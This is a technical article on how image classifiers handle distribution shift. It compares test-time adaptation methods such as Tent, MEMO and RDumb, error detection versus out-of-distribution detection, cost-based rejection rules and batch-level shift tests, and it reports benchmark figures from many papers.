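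Vision-language models such as CLIP now score much higher on some domain benchmarks. On DomainNet, a large DomainBed dataset with several visual styles, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averaged 41.2%. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists a CLIP-based method at 65.5%. This 24-point gap is far larger than any difference between training procedures on DomainBed, but the CLIP model also has a larger and different architecture, so the data doesn't explain the whole gap.

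Researchers disagree about whether such results show robustness. Sketches in DomainNet are not an unfamiliar style for a model trained on millions of sketches from the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks are too easy for CLIP-scale models, possibly because their pretraining data included similar or identical images. Miller and colleagues likewise note that extra data changes what "in-distribution" means, although they still use the term for the task-specific data.

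Overlap with the test images is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the relationship between ID and shifted accuracy for animal photographs from new camera traps, even though ImageNet isn't a camera-trap dataset. For satellite images, pretraining raised accuracy but didn't change that relationship. They suggest that pretraining on ImageNet makes a network better at handling different viewpoints, which helps with new camera traps but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. If they are right, varied data can help with a shift it doesn't contain, provided that it varies in the same respects, such as viewpoint.

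Someone who needs a classifier to work on cartoons has little reason to care whether cartoons still count as a shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest solution in practice would be to collect a small labelled set of them. The distinction matters more when the next shift is unknown, because good results on familiar styles are then weak evidence of how the classifier will perform. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. If nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, adding a million similar photographs does not help a network recognise a cow on sand.

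## Can a trained model be made more robust at test time?

A trained classifier can become much more accurate on corrupted images without new labels or repeating its original training. The gains on natural shifts are smaller, and methods that keep updating the model can eventually make it worse than it was originally.

Some of these methods leave the network's weights unchanged, while others use unlabelled test inputs to update some or all of them.

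### Leaving the weights unchanged

*Test-time augmentation* makes several altered copies of an input, for example by cropping or rotating it, runs the classifier on each copy and averages the class probabilities. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a noisy photo of a cat a "cat" probability of 0.4, but gives three altered copies 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The average of the four is 0.625, so the system answers "cat". This works only if the alterations disturb whatever misled the classifier, because noise that has the same effect on every copy will make the average wrong too.

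Another option is to clean the input before classifying it. A method proposed by Nicholas Carlini and others in 2023 adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model and then classifies the result. It repeats this with fresh noise and returns the most common label. The added noise tends to mask an attacker's small changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label comes up with probability p, the method guarantees that no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.

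With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is very small for a natural shift, since brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.2% of the pixel range exceeds it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that the designer has to know which changes to expect in order to choose the noise.

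The third method, recomputing normalisation statistics, applies to networks with *batch normalisation* layers. Such a layer rescales each feature h as

h′ = γ(h − μ)/s + β

where γ and β are learned weights, and μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation on the training data. Suppose a feature had μ = 2 and s = 1 in training, but noise from a new camera raises these to 5 and 2. With the old statistics, a value of 7 becomes (7 − 2)/1 = 5 before γ and β apply, which is far outside the usual range. With statistics from a batch of new images, it becomes (7 − 5)/2 = 1. The later layers then receive numbers similar to those they saw in training.

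### Updating the weights

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, combined new normalisation statistics with *entropy minimisation*. For a batch of B unlabelled images, Tent computes the average entropy of the predictions,

L = −(1/B) Σⱼ Σ_c p_c(xⱼ) log p_c(xⱼ)

and changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers it. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. By default, Tent predicts labels for a batch before making the update, so each update benefits only later batches.

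Tent makes a classifier's predictions more confident by lowering their entropy. For example, a prediction of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" has an entropy of 0.673, while one of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325. Wang and colleagues justify lowering entropy by showing that confident predictions are more often correct and that stronger corruption raises entropy. But if the classifier starts by giving the noisy cat 0.6 for "dog", the same update makes it more confident in the wrong answer, so Tent relies on the correct predictions in a batch outweighing the wrong ones.

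Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapted the network to one image at a time. MEMO makes altered copies of the image, averages the predictions on them and minimises the entropy of that average:

L = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

MEMO takes one step on all of the network's weights to lower the entropy of its average prediction across altered copies of the test image. It classifies the original image with the updated network, then restores the original weights before the next image. If one copy gets a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and another gets 0.9 for "dog", each prediction has low entropy but their average does not. Lowering the entropy of the average therefore pushes the network to give the copies the same confident answer, whereas lowering the average of the individual entropies would only push it to be confident on each copy.

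*Test-time training* begins during the original training, when the network learns two tasks that share its earlier layers, such as classifying an image and recognising how far it has been rotated. When a new image arrives, the system rotates it by known angles, which provide the correct answers for the second task without human labelling. It then updates the shared layers to recognise these rotations better, which is intended to improve classification too, and classifies the image. An existing classifier that never learned the second task would have to be retrained first.

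### Gains on corrupted images and natural shifts

Wang and colleagues tested models on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They report that new normalisation statistics reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and that Tent reduced it to 14.3%. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a different network on all 75 combinations of corruption and strength. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and new statistics alone raised it by 12.2, so most of the benefit seems to come from the statistics. Tent raised accuracy by 28 points on noise but only 5 on weather effects, where the original model was already fairly accurate.

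Tent reduced accuracy in a few conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The original model was at least 90% accurate on these images, so adaptation had few errors to correct.

Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to compare the methods on ImageNet test sets. The ImageNet-C column shows error relative to an older network's, and the other columns show the percentage of wrong answers. Lower numbers are better in every column.

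| Method | Images used at once | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| Averaging over altered copies | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 |
| New statistics, one image | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| New statistics, batch | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 |
| Tent | 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 |

Tent helps a lot with corruption, moderately with cartoons and other renditions, and hardly at all with ImageNet-A, whose photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a batch of images with the same corruption contains a lot of information about it. The ImageNet-A photographs are difficult for reasons that vary from one to the next, so their average features give little information about what to correct. On a more robust vision transformer, Tent raised the ImageNet-A error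 from 73.9% to 82.1%, while MEMO reduced it to 69.8%.

These gains can add to those from training. Tent reduced the ImageNet-R error of a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.2% to 46.9%. MEMO reduced the ImageNet-A error of a larger network, pretrained on billions of Instagram images, from 54.9% to 43.2%. But with 64 altered copies of each image, MEMO took nearly a second per image, about 40 times as long as single-image normalisation.

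Test-time training did less well in this comparison. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the error of its specially trained network from 22.8% to 21.5%, while averaging predictions over altered copies of each image reduced an ordinary network's error from 22.5% to 19.9%.

The direction of a natural shift can matter too. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a classifier of house numbers to handwritten digits, its error fell from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass through the data. In the opposite direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that also had access to the labelled training data had an error of 38.7%.

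### Small batches and unequal classes

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the shift. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, correcting a shift helps only if the shift exceeds a threshold that depends on the batch size.

Suppose one feature separates cats from dogs. Cats average −1 and dogs +1, each with variance 1, and the classifier answers "dog" above 0. A new camera adds the same amount to every image's feature, so the system moves the threshold to the batch mean. If each image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the standard error of that mean is √(2/n), which is 0.5 for 8 images and 0.1 for 200. Moving the threshold therefore helps when the shift is larger than about 0.5 for the small batch or 0.1 for the large one.

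A large batch doesn't help if the proportions of the classes have changed. If the camera is the same as before but 90% of the images now show dogs, the batch mean is 0.8. The mean has moved because there are more dogs, not because the images of either animal look different, and moving the threshold to match it reduces accuracy from 84% to 62%.

Early evaluations avoided this problem by shuffling the test images. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls such tests "mild" and contrasts them with "wild" ones, in which class proportions change, images arrive one at a time or several corruptions are mixed. Many recent papers report both. The choice of network also matters, because some normalisation layers compute their statistics from each image separately rather than from the whole batch.

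### Long streams and collapse

Entropy minimisation can fail because a model can reach zero entropy by labelling every image "cat" with complete confidence. A model can drift towards this solution because each update makes it more confident in its current answers, including the wrong ones, and the next update starts from the changed model. When Zhang and colleagues let MEMO keep its updates instead of discarding them after each image, the model tended to give every image the same label.

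In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed that the usual tests were too short to reveal how common the problem is. They built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually turns into another while the difficulty stays constant. They also proposed a simple alternative, RDumb, which adapts the model by entropy minimisation but restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches. The table shows a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on an older stream a tenth as long and on their medium-difficulty stream.

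| Method | Shorter stream | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA adapts using only confident predictions that differ from the average of earlier ones. It did very well on the shorter stream but far worse than no adaptation on the longer one. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of its weights at every step, but it still collapsed. EATA, which adds a penalty to ETA for moving away from the original weights, was stable here. With a vision transformer, however, it reached only 38.5% accuracy on the medium-difficulty streams, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

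Recomputing the statistics for each batch can't collapse in this way, because no error carries over to the next batch. It is therefore a good default when batches are large and mixed, although the best adaptation methods are more accurate.

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a stream of 256 batches. This is consistent with the results above, since 7.5 million images make about 117,000 batches of 64. They also found that a filter can be too strict. Their version of EATA differed from recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average, which suggests that the filter left little data for the weight updates.

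*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each of RDumb's resets and that no single reset interval is likely to suit every stream. Newer methods therefore try to reset only when necessary. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) stores an example of each class and regularly checks how the current model labels them. If seven out of ten examples from different classes get the same label, the model is probably collapsing. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also decides which parts of the network to reset, and reports that accuracy rose from 35% to 41% over 20 changes of corruption. Collapse no longer seems inevitable on long streams, but someone has to tune and test these safeguards on streams of realistic length.

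### Adapting when some inputs belong to no known class

A test stream may contain noisy airplanes as well as noisy cats. Entropy minimisation then trains the model to classify the airplanes as "cat" or "dog" with more confidence, which can corrupt the updates and make detection harder.

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested Tent on an equal mix of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and corrupted house numbers. Tent made the model more robust to covariate shift, raising accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%. But it also made the model worse at recognising semantic shift, reducing the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.78 to 0.70.

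One remedy is to exclude unknown classes from the updates, which requires a detector. It has to be a detector of new classes, because one that flagged every shifted input would exclude the noisy cats that the model needs to adapt to. Methods differ in how they make this decision:

- SAR excludes uncertain predictions and those that would produce unstable updates.
- SoTTA keeps only highly confident predictions.
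- OSTTA excludes inputs whose confidence falls after an update.
- UniEnt compares features with class averages, then lowers entropy for inputs it considers known and raises it for the rest.

The table shows how these filters performed when Li and Shelhamer also used them to accept or reject images in the same mixture.

| Method | Known classes answered correctly | House numbers rejected |
|---|---|---|
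| Tent, no filter | 85.3% | 0% |
| SAR | 81.9% | 9.0% |
| SoTTA | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| OSTTA | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| UniEnt | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Every filter that rejects many house numbers also discards many correct answers. UniEnt has the best balance, but its filter still lowers accuracy on the known classes by about 16 points, from the 84.6% that the adapted model gets without it.

The results are worse on ImageNet-C. With no unknown classes and no resets, Tent ended at 9.6% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 18.2%. Adding new but related objects reduced this to 5.6%, and adding textures reduced it to 2.5%. OSTTA was much more stable, with accuracies of 40.6%, 38.3% and 35.2% in the same three settings. But even the methods that stayed accurate had AUROCs near 0.5 for the related objects, so they adapted successfully but could not identify the images they should reject.

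As the proportion of unknown inputs rose from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy with a batch-normalised ResNet-50 fell from 29.6% to 18.4%. With a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately, accuracy stayed between 53% and 56%. Long runs of only unknown images did less damage than mixed batches, probably because unknown images in a mixed batch distort the statistics used to normalise the known ones.

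The methods ranked differently again on ImageNet-R. SoTTA, which had collapsed on ImageNet-C, detected unknown objects with an AUROC of 0.78, while no other method exceeded 0.57. SoTTA's accuracy was 38.8%, slightly below Tent's 41.0%.

Recent methods still separate known from unknown inputs as part of adaptation. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is one example. Detection in such systems supports robust prediction rather than replacing it, but the detector's mistakes can now affect later predictions as well as the current one.

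### More reasoning before an answer

Language models that reason in text before answering can also use more computation at test time, without any change to their weights. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini used for reasoning. More reasoning usually made the models harder to manipulate, although they had not been trained against the particular attacks. It helped most when the correct behaviour was clear and was less reliable when the rules were ambiguous.

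They also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. More reasoning generally improved its accuracy on ImageNet-A and on images altered to mislead other models. It also improved accuracy on the unaltered images, so part of the gain probably comes from better general performance rather than robustness to the shift.

Later work supports the main finding but limits it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can also benefit, but longer reasoning can reduce robustness when the intermediate steps are exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps more when a model is already robust and when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data. If so, reasoning can supplement robust training but is a poor replacement for it.

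Images seem to be the harder case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. The questions don't measure distribution shift directly, and they derive from ones that some model had already failed. Still, a likely explanation is that a model that misreads an image bases its further reasoning on the same misreading, and this would also apply to shifted images, such as blurred ones.

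Reasoning can make visual answers worse. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, counted the visible floors in pictures correctly 59.2% of the time without reasoning and 43.4% with it. A model with tools can go back to the image and enlarge part of it, but more inspection isn't always better. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what either would gain from inspecting an image for longer.

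## Does rejecting unfamiliar inputs remove the model's errors?

Rejecting every unfamiliar input removes the errors on those inputs, but it leaves the errors on familiar ones and discards many correct answers. How much this matters depends on the mix of inputs a system receives.

### Counting errors in 1,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. Of these, 800 are in-distribution (ID), and it labels 95% of them correctly. Another 150 are covariate-shifted, and it labels 70% of those correctly. The last 50 belong to unknown classes, so any label it gives them is wrong. If the classifier answers everything, it makes 40 + 45 + 50 = 135 errors. The table compares this total with some alternatives, assuming perfect detectors.

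| System | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject nothing | 1,000 | 865 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Reject every shifted input | 800 | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Reject only unknown classes | 950 | 865 | 85 | 8.9% |
| Reject every error | 865 | 865 | 0 | 0% |
| Raise accuracy under covariate shift to 80%, reject nothing | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Raise it to 80% and reject unknown classes | 950 | 880 | 70 | 7.4% |

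The perfect shift detector leaves 40 errors and discards 105 correct answers. Better robustness alone removes only 15 errors, because it cannot help with inputs from unknown classes. Combining better robustness with a detector of unknown classes gives 120 more correct answers than the perfect shift detector does, but also 30 more errors.

The choice between these two systems depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If an error is C times as bad as a rejection, the total harm is 40C + 200 for the shift detector and 70C + 50 for the combination. The two are equal at C = 5. Above that, rejecting everything unfamiliar is better than a ten-point gain in robustness, provided that rejected inputs can be handled some other way.

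A perfect error detector would be better than either unless errors are barely worse than rejections, but it is also a much more demanding ideal. If every input were a cat or a dog, for example, perfect error detection would be as hard as perfect prediction, because a system could correct every error by switching the label whenever the detector flagged one.

### The case for targeting errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should aim to reject the inputs a model gets wrong, whichever distribution they come from. They call the inputs that a model labels correctly its scope, and rejecting all other inputs *out-of-model-scope* detection.

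They argue that nobody can say exactly where covariate shift begins. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Calling the images at 80.4% accuracy out-of-distribution (OOD) would mean rejecting images that the model usually gets right. They also point out that researchers don't need a proxy for error in their experiments, because they can use a labelled test set to see which predictions are wrong.

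To test the proxy, they paired each of three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets, covering new classes, covariate shift and adversarial attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 test scenarios. In each, they simulated a perfect OOD detector and measured the share of the network's errors it rejected. Even on the new-class sets, the median share was below 93%. The detector missed more errors under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

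The 93% depends on how common the new classes are. If we remove the covariate-shifted inputs from the example above, a perfect new-class detector catches only 50 of the remaining 90 errors, or 56%. When new classes are rare, most errors are on familiar inputs, and this kind of detector cannot catch them.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were scored on catching the model's errors or on finding OOD inputs. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects an input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. It caught the largest share of errors but did not show this advantage in finding OOD inputs. The comparison is imperfect because they gave the other five detectors the best possible threshold for each test, which a designer could not know in advance.

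Changing the target also suggests fitting the detector only to training images that the model classifies correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a detector fitted to all 50,000 treats those errors as examples of safe inputs. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in how often its rejections were justified.

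This view also appears in other work on safety monitors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on cameras that help aircraft land, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" somewhat differently. Its monitor discards a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its predictions normally rely. It should therefore reject a lucky guess, which an error detector should accept. The stricter definition seems preferable for a landing system, since a model that guesses correctly on one image may guess wrong on the next.

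### Which detectors find errors?

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested five detectors on several ImageNet classifiers, measuring separately how well they caught errors on familiar images, errors under covariate shift and unknown classes. The oldest detector, which uses the highest softmax probability, was the best at finding errors on familiar images for every classifier and generally the best at separating right from wrong answers under covariate shift. No detector was consistently best for unknown classes.

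This makes sense because training a classifier raises the probability of the correct label, so a low top probability is direct evidence of a possible error. But the energy score can indicate that an input is very familiar even when the classifier gives all the labels nearly equal probability.

Their results also show that a shift detector can look worse as the model gets better. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled 36.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, while a CLIP model of similar design correctly labelled 60.6%. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the top-probability detector accepted 71.6% of the renditions for the ResNet-50 and 92.3% for CLIP. A benchmark that counts every accepted rendition as a mistake would score CLIP worse, even though CLIP labelled more of the renditions correctly. CLIP was still overconfident, since at least 31.7% of the renditions (92.3 − 60.6) were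 both accepted and mislabelled.

Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate classifiers, except for a ResNet-50 trained with an updated recipe. Averly and Chao also recommend setting the threshold to accept 95% of *correctly classified* familiar images instead of 95% of all familiar images. This threshold is stricter, and the additional familiar images it rejects are mostly misclassified. With it, all the detectors caught more images from unknown classes, and top probability improved the most.

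*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem with using AUROC to measure error detection. A method that changes the classifier also changes which errors it makes, so the method could raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect, even though this makes the classifier worse.

They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (*AURC*), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Answering one, two, three or all four gives selective risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.146. If the wrong prediction had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 0.063. Making fewer errors also lowers the AURC, so better prediction and better rejection both improve it.

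The table shows some of Jaeger and colleagues' results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC in per cent. "New varieties" are unfamiliar members of a known category. For the new-class tests, the researchers removed the errors on familiar images so they would not obscure the result.

| Test | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| New varieties | 7.0 | 15.8 |
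| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance is better on two of the new-class datasets but worse wherever a correct label exists. No method from the literature consistently beat simple softmax scores across all the datasets. OOD detectors had an advantage mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data.

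Rounding may explain part of the reported weakness of top probability. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, so many that are very close to 1 become exactly 1, and the detector can no longer rank them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Comparisons that ignore this can make a newer detector look better than it is.

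### When errors and unknown classes have different costs

A designer may consider it worse to label an airplane "cat" than to label a dog "cat". *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives the best rejection rule when such errors carry different penalties. Let m be the penalty for mislabelling an input from a known class, u the penalty for labelling an input from an unknown class, and r the penalty for rejecting an input from a known class. Correct answers and rejections of unknown classes carry no penalty.

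For an input x, let q be the probability that it belongs to an unknown class. Let p be the probability of the most likely known label if it does not. The expected costs are

answering: (1 − q)(1 − p)m + qu

rejecting: (1 − q)r

The system should reject when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by 1 − q gives the rule

reject if m(1 − p) + u · q/(1 − q) > r

The term q/(1 − q) is the odds that the input is unknown. It equals the density ratio described earlier, between the unknown classes and the training distribution, multiplied by the ratio of unknown to known inputs. If there are no unknown classes, this term is zero and the rule becomes Chow's rule. If m is zero, the rule depends only on the density ratio, as an ideal OOD detector does.

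Suppose m = 10, u = 20 and r = 1. Without unknown classes, the system should answer whenever p is at least 0.9. If an input has p = 0.98 and odds of 0.05 that it is unknown, the loss from answering is 10 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.2. This is more than r, so the system should reject the input. If another input has p = 0.92 and odds of 0.005, the loss from answering is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the system should answer. The system therefore rejects the input with the higher top probability and answers the other, which no fixed threshold on top probability can reproduce.

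Softmax probabilities are conditional on the input belonging to a known class, so a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier was trained without wolves. One image is a cat with probability 0.45, a dog with 0.45 and a wolf with 0.10, while for another the probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The classifier rescales the cat and dog probabilities to add up to one, which gives a top probability of 0.5 for the first image and 0.9 for the second. Rejecting inputs with a low top probability would therefore remove the first image before the probable wolf. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that such failures can happen for any rejection threshold.

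The rule requires estimates of p and the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues take p from the softmax output and use an existing detector's score in place of the ratio. They add the two terms, weighted by the penalties for errors and rejections, and adjust one parameter until the share of rejected inputs is within a set limit. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplied transformed versions of the two scores, which generally does not give the optimal rule.

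In one test, they mixed equal numbers of CIFAR-100 images and images of house numbers, and counted accepting a house number as three times as bad as misclassifying a CIFAR-100 image. The area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.307 for top probability, 0.258 for the better version of SIRC and 0.205 for their additive rule. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the additive rule was the best on five of eight OOD sets but worse than top probability on the other three. On ImageNet-O, which has deliberately difficult new classes, the area was 0.378 for the additive rule and 0.325 for top probability. An optimal formula can give poor decisions if one of its inputs is poorly estimated, and the density ratio is hard to estimate without examples of the unknown classes.

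This rule has no separate term for covariate shift, so the system should reject a noisy image of a cat only if the noise makes the right label uncertain. But the network's estimate of p may be least reliable on the kinds of images that were rare in its training data.

### Selective classification under shift

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) look for one score that can reject errors on familiar, covariate-shifted and unknown-class inputs. They propose the *margin*, the largest logit minus the second largest. A small margin means another label was almost as plausible.

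One advantage of the margin over top probability is that scaling the logits doesn't change how it ranks inputs. Suppose two inputs have logits of (5, 4, 0) and (5, 3.5, 3.5). Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69, so a detector that uses top probability would reject the second input first. Multiplying every logit by 4 doesn't change either predicted label, but the top probabilities become 0.982 and 0.995, and the order reverses. The second input has the larger margin at both scales.

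The table shows their results for EVA, an accurate ImageNet classifier, as AURC in per cent. The first column is for ImageNet photographs alone, and the others add corrupted images, unknown classes or both.

| Score | ImageNet | With corruption | With unknown classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Top probability | 3.4 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 4.6 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
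| Energy | 6.9 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| ViM | 8.3 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 10.7 |

The margin has the lowest risk except when unknown classes are the only addition. Its advantage is largest when the system answers few inputs. On the mix with unknown classes, risk averaged over coverages up to 10% was 1.0% for the margin and 13.1% for top probability, so top probability would have been a poor choice for a system meant to give only the safest tenth of its answers.

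We can learn little about unknown classes from the last column, because they make up less than 2% of that mix. The margin also wasn't better on every task. On photographs from camera traps in familiar and new places, the margin and top probability had almost the same AURC, about 10%, while the energy score had 34%. On product reviews, top probability was slightly better than the margin.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. The lemma implies that the best score is the ratio

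s(x) = p_c(x)/p_w(x)

Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest errors. The ratio is unknown in practice, so they estimate it from training images. Their version of the nearest-neighbour detector compares how far an input's features are from those of training images the classifier got right and from those of images it got wrong. An image of an unusual cat should score well if the classifier classified similar cats correctly.

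They tested a version of CLIP on ImageNet and mixes of ImageNet with six covariate-shifted sets. The average AURC was 9.8% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance and 5.9% for the new distance. Both use the same features, so most of the improvement seems to come from considering where the model makes errors instead of how far an input is from the training data. The margin alone did slightly better at 5.7%, and adding it to the new distance gave the best result, 5.0%. On product reviews, the best combination improved on top probability by only 0.3 points.

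This approach needs training images that the classifier gets wrong. The CIFAR-10 network has 127 such images, which would be very little data for estimating p_w. The approach also assumes that errors under shift occur near errors in the training data, which is plausible for a blurry photograph but less so for a new camera that causes a different kind of mistake.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) analyse why selective classifiers fail to rank all correct answers above all wrong ones. If a classifier's overall accuracy is a, its highest possible selective accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. In the 1,000-input example, a is 0.865. At 95% coverage, the limit is 0.865/0.95 = 91.1%, and the perfect new-class detector reaches it. At 80% coverage, the limit is 100%, but the perfect shift detector reaches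 only 95%.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to ambiguous inputs, a classifier too limited for the task, bad ranking, too little data, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, usually does little to fix bad ranking. If it changes every confidence of 0.9 to 0.8 and every 0.8 to 0.6, the confidences may be more accurate, but the detector still rejects the same inputs first. Rescaling logits can reorder inputs when there are three or more classes, as in the example above, but they find that the effect is usually small. They recommend scores that use more information about the input, and they treat distribution shift as a separate source of error that needs more robust training.

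### Is the shift harmful?

A system can also test a whole batch of inputs instead of judging each one separately. The usual test checks whether the batch comes from the training distribution. With enough data, it will detect even a slight change in brightness that has no effect on accuracy. It is more useful to test whether the model's error rate has risen by more than an acceptable amount. Guérin and colleagues suggest a similar definition, under which a set of images is OOD for a model if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a limit the user chooses.

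If someone can label a sample of the new inputs, this is a standard statistical problem. Suppose a classifier's usual error rate is 5%, and its operator will tolerate 8%. On the mix of inputs in the example, its error rate is 13.5%. If 27 of 200 labelled inputs are wrong, a simple 95% lower bound on the true error rate is

0.135 − √(log 20/(2 × 200)) = 0.048

This bound is below 8%, so the test raises no alarm. With 135 errors in 1,000 labelled inputs, the bound is 9.6%, and the test raises an alarm. In 2021 Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed a version that an operator can check after every new label. Repeating the simple test that often would eventually cause a false alarm, so their method corrects for the repeated checks.

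Labels are often slow or expensive to get. In 2022, Tom Ginsberg and others proposed a test that needs none for the new batch. It trains more classifiers to agree with the original model on the training data but disagree with it on the new inputs. If they can disagree much more on the new batch than on familiar data that wasn't used for training, the training data do not determine the answers for that batch, and the model's predictions may be unreliable. If a batch of images is only brighter and every classifier that fits the training data still labels it the same way, the test treats the shift as harmless.

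Without labels, possible disagreement between classifiers is only indirect evidence of error. The original model may be right even where other classifiers could disagree, and all of them may share the same mistake. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) mentions theoretical work in which a learner may reject an entire test distribution, as one alternative to rejecting individual inputs when the shift can be arbitrary.

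A batch test also cannot identify which answers to withhold. In the 1,000-input example, an alarm would be justified because the error rate had become too high, but stopping the system would discard 865 correct answers along with the 135 errors. Such a test is better suited to deciding when to investigate or retrain a model than to replacing a detector that works on individual inputs.

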